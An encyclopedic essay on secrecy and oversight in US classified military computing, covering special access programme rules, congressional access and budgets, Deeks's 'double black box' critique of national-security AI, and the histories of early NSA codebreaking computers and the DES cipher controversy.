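# Secrecy in Classified Military Computing and the Oversight of Dual-Use AI Hardware

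## How military secrecy works and who may look inside it

Classified military computing is the design, purchase and use of computers, chips and software under a government's secrecy laws. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have done this work with private manufacturers since the 1940s, at first largely to break codes and later also to protect their own messages, search intercepted communications and guide weapons. They now use commercial artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the chips that run them, on networks closed to the public. Many of the manufacturers also sell related technology to banks, phone companies and foreign governments, so a secret arrangement between a company and a state can affect people who never hear of it. Independent reviewers can check such an arrangement only if the government gives them access. The United States publishes its rules on access in some detail,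 even for programmes whose existence it will not confirm.

### Levels, need to know and special access

Presidents write the American rules on classified information more often than Congress does. According to *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a Congressional Research Service background paper, presidents' executive orders usually set who may classify information, at what levels, who may read it, and how and when it is declassified. Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, ranks information by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. In the text published by the Information Security Oversight Office, Confidential means damage to national security, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. For at least the two upper levels, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage.

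A security clearance means that the government has investigated a person and trusts them with information classified up to a given level. To see any particular piece of that information, they must also have a need to know, meaning that their task requires it.

A special access programme imposes stricter limits than a secret's classification level alone would. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the department sets one up when a statute requires it, or when the threat to specific information is exceptional and ordinary controls look insufficient. The department admits only as many people as necessary. Each must have a clearance and a need to know, pass further personnel checks, and contribute to the programme's execution or oversight. At least on paper, overseeing the programme is therefore a proper reason to have access.

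The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines the kinds of special access programme. The department admits that an acknowledged programme exists but classifies its technologies, materials and techniques. It hides the existence of an unacknowledged programme from anyone without authorisation. Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, once had this status, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, on the ground that the reporting would harm national security.

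Companies, like people, need clearance to hold classified information and do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these facility clearances for the Pentagon. The work runs on classified networks, which the government keeps physically separate from the public internet. The Pentagon's cloud levels for these networks are IL6 and IL7. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on the security of such systems. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, head of a committee that can issue binding security directives to the systems' operators, according to *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026).

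### One contract, from clearance to delivery

Suppose the US Air Force wants a small firm to build a computer that picks faint radar signals out of noise, and wants no rival to learn that the computer exists. The firm first needs a facility clearance. At that point, DCSA and the sponsoring agency know that the firm is a candidate for secret work, but DCSA does not need the design to decide whether to grant the clearance.

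The Air Force asks the Pentagon's Special Access Program Central Office to open a project. Under Department of Defense procedure, the Air Force then has 45 days to file a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why ordinary controls will not protect it, propose whether the project should be acknowledged or unacknowledged, and state the conditions for ending the protection. A working group of special-access directors from across the department assesses the plan. If nobody reaches a decision or grants a waiver within 210 days, the project automatically moves towards termination.

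In 1987 Congress passed 10 U.S.C. 119, the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section, which bars the department from starting such a programme until it has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. The department's own procedure specifies the 30-day wait only for a new "umbrella", its term for a top-level grouping of programmes, and the department expects new umbrellas to be rare. When officials place a new secret under an existing umbrella, they must tell the committees of the change, but the procedure sets no waiting period. Our imaginary computer would probably be placed under an existing umbrella.

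The Air Force can now sign the contract. It attaches DD Form 254, which lists the classified information involved in the work and the protection it needs. Because the programme is unacknowledged, the form is also classified and goes to the responsible security office. Someone already in the programme must nominate each engineer the firm assigns to the work. The engineers must hold a Secret or Top Secret clearance, accept that they may face a random polygraph, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Colleagues who design the firm's commercial products are told nothing about the programme, and the firm's representatives may see only the information their contract covers.

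Security inspectors will visit the workshop to check how the contractor protects secrets. The department plans to end DCSA's industrial security role in special access programmes by July 2029, and each military component must name another office to do the job to standards at least as strict. The component buying the computer will therefore choose who inspects its contractor's security. The Pentagon's weapons testers assess whether the computer finds radar signals, but only if they have selected the programme for oversight. Financial auditors may also come in, under a process that limits their briefings to what the audit requires.

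Planners at the combatant commands should learn what the machine does before delivery, once officials expect it to have an operational effect within 36 months. Commanders gain authority to plan with it later, after a legal review. The public may hear of it years afterwards or never. If the Secretary decides to declassify information about the programme, the committees normally get 14 days' notice, but 10 U.S.C. 119 sets no deadline for telling the public. The department can also archive a finished programme with all its protections in place.

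### Why governments keep such secrets, and what critics suspect

The strongest reason to hide a programme's existence is that an enemy can easily counter some capabilities once it knows about them. A codebreaking machine may take years and a fortune to build, but the other side can defeat it in a week by changing ciphers. A radar processor is similarly vulnerable if the opponent can alter the signal. In these cases, knowing that the machine exists gives the enemy most of what it needs, so leaving the programme unacknowledged can make sense even when its blueprints are safe.

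Secrecy also protects sources. If a computer is built to process traffic from one tapped cable, anyone who learns its specification can discover the tap. A human source, if exposed, may face prison or death. Designs need protection too, because a rival that copies a chip saves the years its inventor spent on dead ends. A list of suppliers would show an adversary which companies to target for theft, recruitment or sabotage. Governments have reason to take sabotage seriously. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April* (2026), relaying a Politico investigation, describes an American office that develops supply-chain interference and ways to trick adversaries into installing faulty components. A Pentagon spokesman called the claims "simply not true".

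Another reason for caution is that nobody can take back a disclosure, while an official who withholds a fact today can still release it next year.

Critics suspect other motives for secrecy. Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Its drafters evidently thought officials might be tempted to do so. Secrecy spares a supplier public comparison with a cheaper rival, and managers suffer few consequences for a failed project that nobody may mention.

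A dispute from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to separate the two sets of motives. On July 30 the Pentagon's weapons testing office put 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied in a letter that public reports help to get critical deficiencies fixed before they injure or kill service members. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quoted the letter and noted a legal duty to publish the reports online. The department's argument has some force for future reports but much less for old ones, which any competent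 foreign service could have downloaded years ago. The department has also sought wider power over unclassified material. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a legislative proposal that would let the Secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", the label officials had already used to keep a congressional audit of the F-35 fighter from the public.

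The arguments for secrecy are mostly about keeping information from enemies and the public. The main objection to admitting a trusted inspector with a clearance is that each extra person is one more possible leak. The central disagreement over oversight is how much that risk should count, and the access rules in effect reflect the Pentagon's judgment.

### Who may look inside

Congress has the broadest right of access to secret military programmes. Each year the Secretary of Defense must send the defence committees a report stating the total funding requested for special access programmes and, for each one, a brief description, major milestones, and past and projected costs. A separate report must justify each new programme and identify existing ones that resemble it, which helps the committees spot duplication. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 rules, an individual's access depends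 on their position in Congress.

| Person | Acknowledged and unacknowledged programmes | Waived programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager of a defence or intelligence committee | Yes, within the committee's remit | Yes, within the committee's remit |
| Other members of the defence committees | Yes | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
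| Other members of the intelligence committees | Intelligence programmes only | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| One staff member per party on each of these committees | Yes, at the staff directors' request | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| Members of Congress on other committees | Case by case, after consultation with defence committee leaders | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
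| A member's personal staff | No | No |

The Federation of American Scientists once put the number of legislators who may hear of a waived programme at eight. The statute names six defence committees and subcommittees, each with a chair and a ranking member, so the limit is closer to twelve posts, though one person may hold more than one of them. The 2024 rules add the leaders of the intelligence committees for programmes in their field. Few members of this very small group are likely to be engineers.

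Legislators also depend on the Pentagon to reach the people who know most. Under Department of Defense policy, no contractor may give special-access material to members of Congress or their staff without the central office's approval. Aftergood (2011) reported in *Air Force SAP Policy Limits Congressional Contacts* that the Air Force adopted a similar ban in 2010 that also covered its own employees. For intelligence work, by contrast, title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, requires secrecy agreements for people outside government to state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. An engineer on a secret intelligence computer could fall under both rules and would be wise to consult a lawyer before contacting Congress.

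The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, can get access for specific projects. The central office first consults the defence committees' leaders, unless legislation has already assigned GAO the task. Each department also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own powers to audit and investigate. The Pentagon's inspector general has wide access, but the Inspector General Act lets the Secretary of Defense stop an audit that would touch sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters. The Secretary must then give Congress the reasons.

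The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, chooses which special access programmes to put under testing oversight, in coordination with the Pentagon's acquisition and research offices. According to GAO, the director's staff has shrunk from 126 to 30, which makes the choice of programmes more important.

Courts are the least able to look inside secret programmes. A judge encounters one only when a lawsuit or prosecution involves it. Under the department's rules, only the Deputy Secretary or the central office can approve special access for judicial staff. The government can also ask the court to exclude evidence as a state secret.

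### How secret money appears in the budget

Every secret computer needs an appropriation, and the published budget gives the public a partial view of classified spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) totals the lines labelled "classified programs" in the Pentagon's published request for fiscal year 2025 at $89.9 billion, or 10.6% of a discretionary request of $849.8 billion. The true figure may be higher, since the department does not label every classified programme as such. The budget shows which military department requested the money and whether it is for operations, procurement or research, but not what it buys.

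A department's budget request can mislead about who will spend the money, because it may include "pass-through" funding, which one body requests and another spends. The Air Force and Space Force together requested $45.1 billion of it. Some of the Pentagon's classified money reaches intelligence agencies this way. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to move pass-through requests out of the Air Force's accounts in its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2019. The first Trump administration asked for further study, and the final law left the provision out.

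The committees receive more detail than the public does, through classified annexes and briefings. For waived programmes, the most secret category, the Pentagon presents its budget justification only to the committee staff directors. The Congressional Research Service also raises the question of whether members and staff have the time and access to review what they are entitled to see.

### Dual-use goods and export control

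Much of the hardware in these programmes is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A processor that trains a chatbot can also sort drone footage. Governments cannot classify a product that anyone can order from a catalogue, so they restrict who may obtain it through export control laws, which require a licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to certain countries, users or uses. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. Unlike a cleared inspector, the officials who enforce export control must find out what a foreign buyer does with a chip after it arrives, sometimes inside a building that another government keeps secret.

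### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes this oversight harder. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay that previews her book, she describes national security decision-making as one black box, because it is classified and the executive is hard to check. Congressional overseers have small staffs and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. A modern AI model is a second black box, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot trace how it reached a recommendation. When an agency uses such a model, outsiders cannot see the decision, and the officials who make it cannot fully explain it. Those officials may be unable to tell an overseer whether a strike was lawful or who was at fault for a mistaken one.

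Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the statute that governs covert action. Failing that, she thinks Congress should at least require reports on how agencies use AI, as it already does for offensive cyber operations. She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent expert staff, and an interagency review of the riskiest tools. She wants government lawyers involved early, when officials are still deciding whether to use a model at all and on what data. She also identifies less familiar sources of oversight outside the federal government: allies that share operations, states and localities, and technology companies. Each can see some of what the agencies are doing and can withhold something the government needs if it objects. Their leverage is uneven, since a company that depends on defence contracts has a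 reason to stay quiet.

Cleared overseers already exist, with legal rights of access and long experience of keeping secrets, and a defender of the present system can cite them. Deeks largely accepts this defence, and wants to rely on committees, inspectors general, courts, government lawyers and whistleblowers, among other checks. But access does less to help overseers understand the systems they are shown. The annual report under 10 U.S.C. 119 must cover a programme's description, milestones and cost, which are sensible things to ask about for an aircraft or a radar computer. Congress did not require the report to cover how often a system is wrong, what data its makers trained it on, or who tested it, so a committee has to think to ask for that information.

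## Codebreaking computers built with industry, 1943 to 1962

Congress first required annual reports on special access programmes in 1987. By then, codebreakers had been ordering secret computers from outside engineers for more than forty years, and for most of that time the codebreakers themselves decided how much checking to do.

### Colossus

In 1943 Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the British Post Office's research station in north-west London, began building Colossus for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. The Post Office was a government department that ran the telephone network, so no company stood to profit. Its engineers knew how to keep large numbers of electronic valves (vacuum tubes) working reliably, which many people then thought impossible.

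Colossus was used to help break messages that the German army's high command sent over teleprinter links, enciphered by a machine made by the firm Lorenz. A teleprinter sends each character as five on-off signals. The Lorenz machine combined each character with another generated by a set of wheels, so that two like signals gave "off" and two unlike signals gave "on". Five of the wheels moved at every character. Another five sometimes stood still, a weakness the codebreakers could exploit. Bill Tutte, a Bletchley mathematician, looked at the changes from one character to the next and saw that a stationary wheel contributed no change.

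Tutte's test used only the first two of the five signals. The codebreakers guessed a starting position for the two regular wheels that governed those signals, removed the wheels' effect from the changes in the cipher text, and combined the two results. The combined result was "off" about 55% of the time if the guess was right and about half the time if it was wrong. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 1,271 combinations to try. Colossus read the message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, generated the wheel patterns electronically, counted the "off" results for each combination and printed the high counts. The first machine took about 21 minutes to test every combination on a 5,000-character message. People and other machines did the rest of the deciphering.

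The first Colossus worked on a real message in February 1944, and ten were in use when Germany surrendered. The British then broke up eight of them, and Flowers burned his drawings on orders. The government released photographs of Colossus in 1975. The wartime files were opened more widely in 1977, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history since released in part. While Colossus remained secret, ENIAC, a calculating machine that the US Army unveiled in 1946, was regarded as the first electronic computer.

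The US Navy's wartime machines are still less well known. *The Navy Codebreakers and Their Digital Computers*, a chapter on the engineering history site ETHW, cites historian Colin Burke's finding that by the time Japan surrendered, the Americans were building electronic machines with twice as many tubes as Colossus.

### Engineering Research Associates and Atlas

Eastman Kodak, National Cash Register, Bell Telephone Laboratories and IBM all built codebreaking equipment for the American services during the war. Afterwards, several firms turned down such work. Snyder (1977) explained in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* that the firms disliked the clearances and physical security, and saw no profit in machines with such limited uses. Samuel Snyder had worked for the NSA and its predecessors from 1936 to 1964 and was proud of the work.

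A group of naval officers who knew of the problem formed their own supplier, Engineering Research Associates (ERA). It started in St Paul, Minnesota, in early 1946 and grew out of a wartime aircraft builder, according to the VIP Club, a local association of computer industry retirees. The Navy's Bureau of Ships gave ERA one blanket contract that let the Bureau order numbered "tasks" at short notice.

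Task 13 was Atlas. Most earlier codebreaking machines had been built for a single problem, which sometimes disappeared before the machine was ready. In the summer of 1946 Lieutenant Commander James Pendergrass, a Navy mathematician, attended a lecture course on computers at the University of Pennsylvania. He came back arguing for a machine that could be programmed for a range of problems, and backed his argument with sample programs.

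ERA delivered Atlas on 8 December 1950, and it was running before Christmas. It cost about $950,000 and had about 2,700 tubes, according to Snyder's *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (1964). It held its instructions and data on a spinning magnetic drum, so its speed depended partly on the programmer's skill. On average, a program waited 8,500 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the right spot on the drum to come round, but a programmer who spaced the instructions well could cut the wait to 32. One of the machine's major jobs was Venona, the effort to read intercepted Soviet espionage messages, according to an NSA history quoted by the VIP Club.

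ERA planned to sell the same computer commercially as the ERA 1101 (1101 is 13 in binary). It built only one, for its own office in Arlington, because the more powerful civilian version of Atlas II was already on the way.

The Navy kept secret what it wanted machines like Atlas for, but the hardware was never much of a secret. In 1948, two years before delivering Atlas, ERA gave the National Bureau of Standards a report on a computer of similar design. Abel, a slow copy of Atlas that the Navy had used to train programmers, went to George Washington University and ended up in 1963 at a high school in Silver Spring, Maryland.

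### Nomad and Harvest

The codebreakers' next big order was Nomad, a machine meant to sort huge files of data on magnetic tape. Raytheon was not the lowest bidder, but it won the contract in 1951 because its engineers seemed to understand the problem best. Its project manager did not get a full clearance, which made it hard to explain to him why the machine needed some of its features, and a key tape expert resigned. The NSA had spent about $3.25 million by the time it cancelled the project in June 1954. Snyder thought it would be comforting but not quite honest to blame the contractor, because the agency had ordered construction before settling the design, had not looked hard enough at what bidders could do, and had too few technical staff to supervise.

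In May 1955 IBM approached the NSA about Stretch, a research programme aimed at a computer one hundred to two hundred times as powerful as the best then available. IBM had spent millions on the research and said it lacked the money to build a machine. It offered the NSA the first one for $3.5 million. The agency's specialists thought this was a great bargain but turned it down, because the fast memory was unproven and they wanted a design better suited to their work, which involved comparing enormous quantities of text more than doing arithmetic. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted much the same offer for its Los Alamos laboratory. The NSA instead paid IBM just under $2 million for three studies, covering memory, tape and overall design.

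These led to Harvest, which was a Stretch computer with a large extra unit attached. An ordinary computer fetches an instruction, fetches a number or two, carries out the instruction and stores the result. Harvest's extra unit drew two continuous streams of characters from memory, compared or combined them as they passed, looked things up in tables, counted whatever the programmer had specified, and sent a third stream back. It descended from Abner, a computer that Army codebreakers built in 1952. Abner had an instruction nicknamed "Swish" that ran two streams of characters past each other and counted the matches.

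Harvest arrived in early 1962, about 15 months late and 32% over the original estimate. It took 0.3 microseconds to process a character instead of the planned 0.2. Its fast memory was also slower than promised, though the automatic tape library met all its targets. The machine ran until 1976, when its mechanical parts wore out, according to *Harvest*, a talk by Capek, a retired IBM researcher.

Here too, the engineering came out fairly openly. IBM's designers published a book on Stretch in 1962 that included a chapter on the Harvest unit, unrevealingly titled "A Non-Arithmetic Extension". In 2010 the NSA declassified a set of planning and design documents, which fpgacpu.ca's *HARVEST* collects.

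### Project Lightning

Lightning supposedly began at a cocktail party in July 1956. As Snyder tells it, Lieutenant General Ralph Canine, the NSA's director, lost patience with talk of machines that never caught up with demand and shouted, "Build me a thousand megacycle machine! I'll get the money!" Production computers at the time ran at about one megacycle, or a million cycles a second. Within days the agency had a five-year, $25 million research programme.

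In *Lightning*, an article then classified Secret, Campaigne explained why the NSA wanted so much speed. Codebreakers had sometimes beaten competent cipher designers with a computing effort that others thought impossible, as with the German Enigma machine. A designer who underestimates his opponent's computers will trust a cipher that he should have replaced. Campaigne conceded that buying many ordinary machines would have done nearly as well for most of the NSA's work, but the agency wanted both more machines and faster ones.

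IBM, Remington Rand Univac and RCA worked on the main problem. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology pursued ideas that were unlikely to work, and the University of Kansas invented an instrument to display the pulses because standard ones were too slow. Light travels about a foot in a billionth of a second, so if one part of a computer needed a result from another within that time, the two had to be less than a foot apart.

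The researchers pursued three main technologies. One used microwave circuits that represented 0 and 1 by the timing of their oscillations. Another used thin magnetic films. The third used cryotrons, switches kept near absolute zero, where some metals lose all electrical resistance until a magnetic field restores it. Transistors looked promising too, but other programmes were already paying for that work and the NSA left it to them.

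As the programme was ending in about 1962, Wigington judged in *The LIGHTNING Program* that it had come within a factor of two to five of its goals. That is a generous reading of his own numbers. The electrical pulses were as fast as intended, but a memory of useful size took 170 to 200 billionths of a second per cycle against a target of 10 to 20. He expected to cut this to 100 within six months. The cryotrons disappointed because they were a poor electrical match for the wiring that connected them. By Snyder's own account, most of the commercial computers that followed relied mainly on transistors and integrated circuits, the approach Lightning had not taken.

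### What each side got

No commercial customer would have paid for Harvest's text-comparing unit, and the NSA could not have built a Stretch computer by itself. The other projects involved roughly the same exchange, in which the agency got machines that commercial customers would not fund and the firm got research money, trained engineers and sometimes a product. The NSA wanted its suppliers to find other buyers because wider sales would lower costs. Wigington wrote that the agency kept telling the Lightning contractors "we cannot afford to be the sole customer for a given technology". Lightning's researchers published over 160 journal articles and filed 320 patent applications.

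Snyder's two histories trace several secret projects into commercial catalogues:

| Secret machine | Contractor | Delivered | What reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | ERA | December 1950 | ERA 1101 (one built) |
| Atlas II | ERA | October 1953 | Univac 1103 |
| Nomad | Raytheon | Cancelled June 1954 | Datamatic 1000, the first of a Honeywell line |
| Bogart, for tidying up data | ERA, by then part of Remington Rand | July 1957 | Features of the Univac 490 and Control Data 1604 |
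| Solo, a desk-sized transistor computer | Philco | March 1958 | Transac S-1000 |
| Harvest | IBM | Early 1962 | No commercial model; some influence on IBM's System/360 |

Several of Raytheon's leading Nomad engineers left shortly before the project was cancelled and founded a company that sold circuit cards based partly on that work.

### What secrecy cost and what it protected

The people who built these machines, especially the British, lost credit for them. Flowers could not cite Colossus when he sought support for later work. ERA could describe its drum memories at conferences if it left out the codebreaking. American industry therefore lost much less to secrecy than British industry did. Snyder nevertheless complained that a "policy of anonymity" had kept the codebreaking agencies out of the published history of computing.

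Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for duplicated work. The Army and Navy built separate first computers, Abner for about $600,000 and Atlas for about 50 percent more. But the Army had read Pendergrass's report in December 1946 and studied the Atlas design before choosing a different one. The two services also had a history of poor coordination. In 1940 they had divided the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages by date, with the Army taking the even days and the Navy the odd ones, an arrangement Johnson calls a horror from the codebreaker's point of view.

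The loss of independent judgement is harder to measure. Insiders wrote nearly all the early accounts of what these machines achieved, and some of their claims became stronger over time. In the early 1960s Wigington thought it "highly probable" that Lightning research had produced the diodes that fixed a fault in Harvest's memory, but said that nobody had traced the connection. By 1977 Snyder stated it as fact. He also called Solo "undoubtedly" the first fully transistorised computer in the world, although Britain's atomic research laboratory at Harwell had one working in 1955. Harvest's best-known performance figure, 100 to 200 times faster than existing equipment on most jobs, is an estimate that NSA staff made in 1957 from a paper design.

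Still, the agencies had a real reason for secrecy. Soviet officers who knew that American codebreakers were reading Venona messages could warn the agents named in them. But secrecy failed to keep the project from the Soviets, whose spies had reported it by the end of the 1940s, while the American public did not hear of it officially until 1995. The long silence about wartime successes is harder to defend. Campaigne, writing for cleared colleagues in about 1959, already described the Enigma example as "almost innocuous", but the public did not learn of it for another fifteen years or so.

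### Who checked the work

Most of the checking was technical review by the customer. Bureau of Ships inspectors controlled the quality of ERA's machines, and Snyder credits them for ERA's record of delivering equipment that worked. Before ordering Harvest, the NSA had 14 programmers and three engineers test the design on paper against 15 typical problems, and a later evaluation examined IBM's prices. The review was competent, apparently reflecting a lesson from Nomad, but everyone involved wanted a faster machine.

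Approval for Lightning came from a much higher level. The Deputy Secretary of Defense agreed to it in October 1956, James Killian endorsed it at a White House conference that December, and President Eisenhower backed it personally. The NSA then supervised the programme lightly, relying on formal reviews twice a year for the first eighteen months and never having more than a few people directly on it. Wigington thought more staff in the middle phase would have focused the research sooner.

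Outside panels, including the Hoover Commission and one led by the scientist William Baker, examined the NSA as a whole in the 1950s. Congress had no permanent intelligence committee until 1976.

In August 1950 the News and Observer (1950) of Raleigh, North Carolina, alleged that the Navy had given a secret wartime-priority project to an inexperienced company when better-qualified ones existed, and that the officers who arranged the deal had then joined the company as well-paid vice presidents. The company was ERA. Snyder's account that established firms were refusing such contracts partly answers the allegation, as does the fact that Atlas worked when it arrived four months later, but neither settles whether the officers had a conflict of interest. Readers in 1950 could not have judged the allegation because the newspaper could not say what the contract was for.

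During the 1990s, the NSA's history centre brought in six visiting scholars and gave clearances to two of them, including the historian Burke. He wanted to find out whether anyone could write a complete history of the agency's computers. In the resulting book, the NSA's *It Wasn't All Magic*, he argued that wartime emergencies and the government's refusal to fund long-term research had kept the Navy from inventing the modern computer.

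## Two encryption designs reviewed in secret: DES and the Clipper chip

Only the codebreakers had to rely on Atlas or Harvest. A cipher sold to banks and government offices raises a harder problem, because its users must trust a design they cannot judge, and the people best able to judge it may also want to break it. In the United States, most of those people worked for the NSA. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the agency largely controlled American knowledge of cryptography until the 1970s, and the most advanced techniques were classified.

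The government twice asked the public to accept a cipher that had been reviewed in secret. It published the full Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, but kept the reasons for its design secret. When it announced the Clipper chip in 1993, it kept the cipher itself secret.

### A published cipher with secret reasons

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a civilian agency, wanted one cipher for all the government's unclassified computer data. The NSA was the obvious designer but did not want the job. Landau (2000) explains in *Standing the Test of Time* that the NSA worried that people who learned to crack one of its ciphers might then be able to attack the others. NBS asked industry for designs in May 1973, received few, and asked again in August 1974.

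IBM answered with a cipher that grew out of its work on cash machines. A bank had asked IBM to stop thieves from emptying a machine by tapping its line, recording the message that authorised a payment, and sending it repeatedly. Walter Tuchman led the IBM team, and the NSA gave him a clearance and worked with him on the design.

DES takes 64 bits (binary digits) of a message at a time and splits them into two halves. In each of 16 rounds, it scrambles one half with 48 bits of the key, combines the result with the other half using the same like-or-unlike rule as the Lorenz machine, and swaps the halves. The scrambling depends on eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Without them, the cipher would reduce to simple equations that an attacker could solve for the key. NBS published the full tables in March 1975, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen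 the entries.

That omission dominated a 42-person workshop that NBS held in September 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the exchanges. A Bell Labs participant named Sloan observed that the tables looked constructed rather than random, and Tuchman agreed. He said IBM had picked tables that made the cipher stronger and, among those, had chosen the ones that needed the least circuitry. When IBM applied for permission to export the cipher, it had found that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". The NSA had asked it not to reveal those principles or the details of any attack it had tried. Tuchman could say only that 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut.

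John Scantlin, whose company was considering using DES to move large sums of money, replied that he knew how the cipher worked but not why. He feared a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let anyone who knew of it read the messages. Julian Bigelow, the chairman, thought the idea foolish. An intelligence agency could plausibly have worked through a manufacturer, since the CIA and its West German counterpart already secretly owned the Swiss encryption maker Crypto AG. But nobody at the workshop could point to a fault in the tables.

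### How long it takes to try every key

The other objection was that the key was too short. Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his colleague Whitfield Diffie made this argument, which required no access to secrets. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. An attacker who has one message in both its plain and enciphered forms can try each key in turn.

Diffie and Hellman imagined a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. At a combined 10^12 keys a second, the machine would test all 7.2 × 10^16 possible DES keys in about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. On average, it would find the right key in half that time. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work, so eight more bits would multiply it by 256.

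| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 10^12 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | Under 5 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 213 days |
| 80 bits (the Clipper chip) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years |

Hardly anyone disputed the arithmetic, but people disagreed about how much a key-search machine would cost and when it could be built. According to the National Bureau of Standards, an earlier workshop, also in 1976, had estimated that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. Tuchman put the cost nearer $200 million and did not believe anyone would build it. Hellman answered that the time needed for a given calculation was falling tenfold every five years. This was his best point, because a government standard stays in use for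 a long time, and an estimate that was reassuring in 1976 would be much less so by 1990.

Howard Campaigne, who had explained Project Lightning to his NSA colleagues, chaired the workshop's mathematics group and told it that there was no real limit on the size of the key. An NBS official disagreed, citing manufacturers. Motorola had indicated that making its chip 10% more complex would probably delay production by about two years, and Collins Radio had said it could not make its high-speed chip with a longer key.

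Most workshop participants accepted 56-bit keys for ordinary business use, reassured that anyone who wanted more security could encrypt twice with two different keys. Landau's account makes clear that this was a mistake, even though the workshop was open to sceptics and included some very good mathematicians. An attacker with a matching pair of plain and enciphered text can encrypt the plain text under every possible first key, decrypt the enciphered text under every possible second key, and look for a result that appears in both lists. This takes little more time than breaking DES once, though it needs an enormous amount of storage. Encrypting three times does add security.

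Hellman himself conceded that DES was probably the best standard then available. He wanted the classified material released all the same.

### The Senate's answer

The accusations reached Congress in 1977. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, then about a year old, had its staff investigate. They interviewed people from the NSA, NBS, IBM and other organisations, and analysed more than 200 pages of public and private papers. The full study was classified, but in April 1978 the committee released a four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

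The committee rejected the critics' charge of sabotage, finding that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way" and that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the relevant decisions. But it also found that the NSA had indirectly helped to develop the structure of the tables and had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", so the critics were largely right that the agency had influenced the key.

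IBM gave a more mundane explanation for the 56 bits. Its engineers wanted eight of the original 64 bits for detecting errors when the key moved between parts of a machine. In an account declassified decades later, the NSA said it had pressed for 48 bits and compromised with IBM on 56. At 48 bits, the machine Diffie and Hellman described could have tried every key in less than five minutes. The engineers may well have wanted the error-checking bits too, but the NSA's account makes it hard to believe that error checking alone determined the key length.

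The committee said it was in no position to settle scientific arguments about whether 56 bits was enough. It reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. It also noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. The committee wanted NBS to keep watching for advances in computing that might weaken the cipher.

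A reader in 1978 could not check any of this, because the summary did not name the scientists and the reasons for the tables stayed secret.

### What the tables were for

The first real check came from outside the government, when two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method called differential cryptanalysis around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's original team, disclosed that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it.

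The main difficulty in attacking DES is that unknown key bits enter every table in every round. The method gets round this by encrypting two messages that differ in a known way. Suppose they arrive at a table as *a* and *b*, and DES combines each with the same key bits *k*. The difference between the results is the difference between *a* and *b*, because *k* cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into the table without knowing the key. The difference coming out is uncertain, but some values are more likely than others. In the first table, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and eight of those pairs produce outputs that differ by 0010. By linking likely differences from round to round, the attacker can predict a path through the cipher, encrypt a vast number of pairs until one follows it, and use that pair to work out part of the key.

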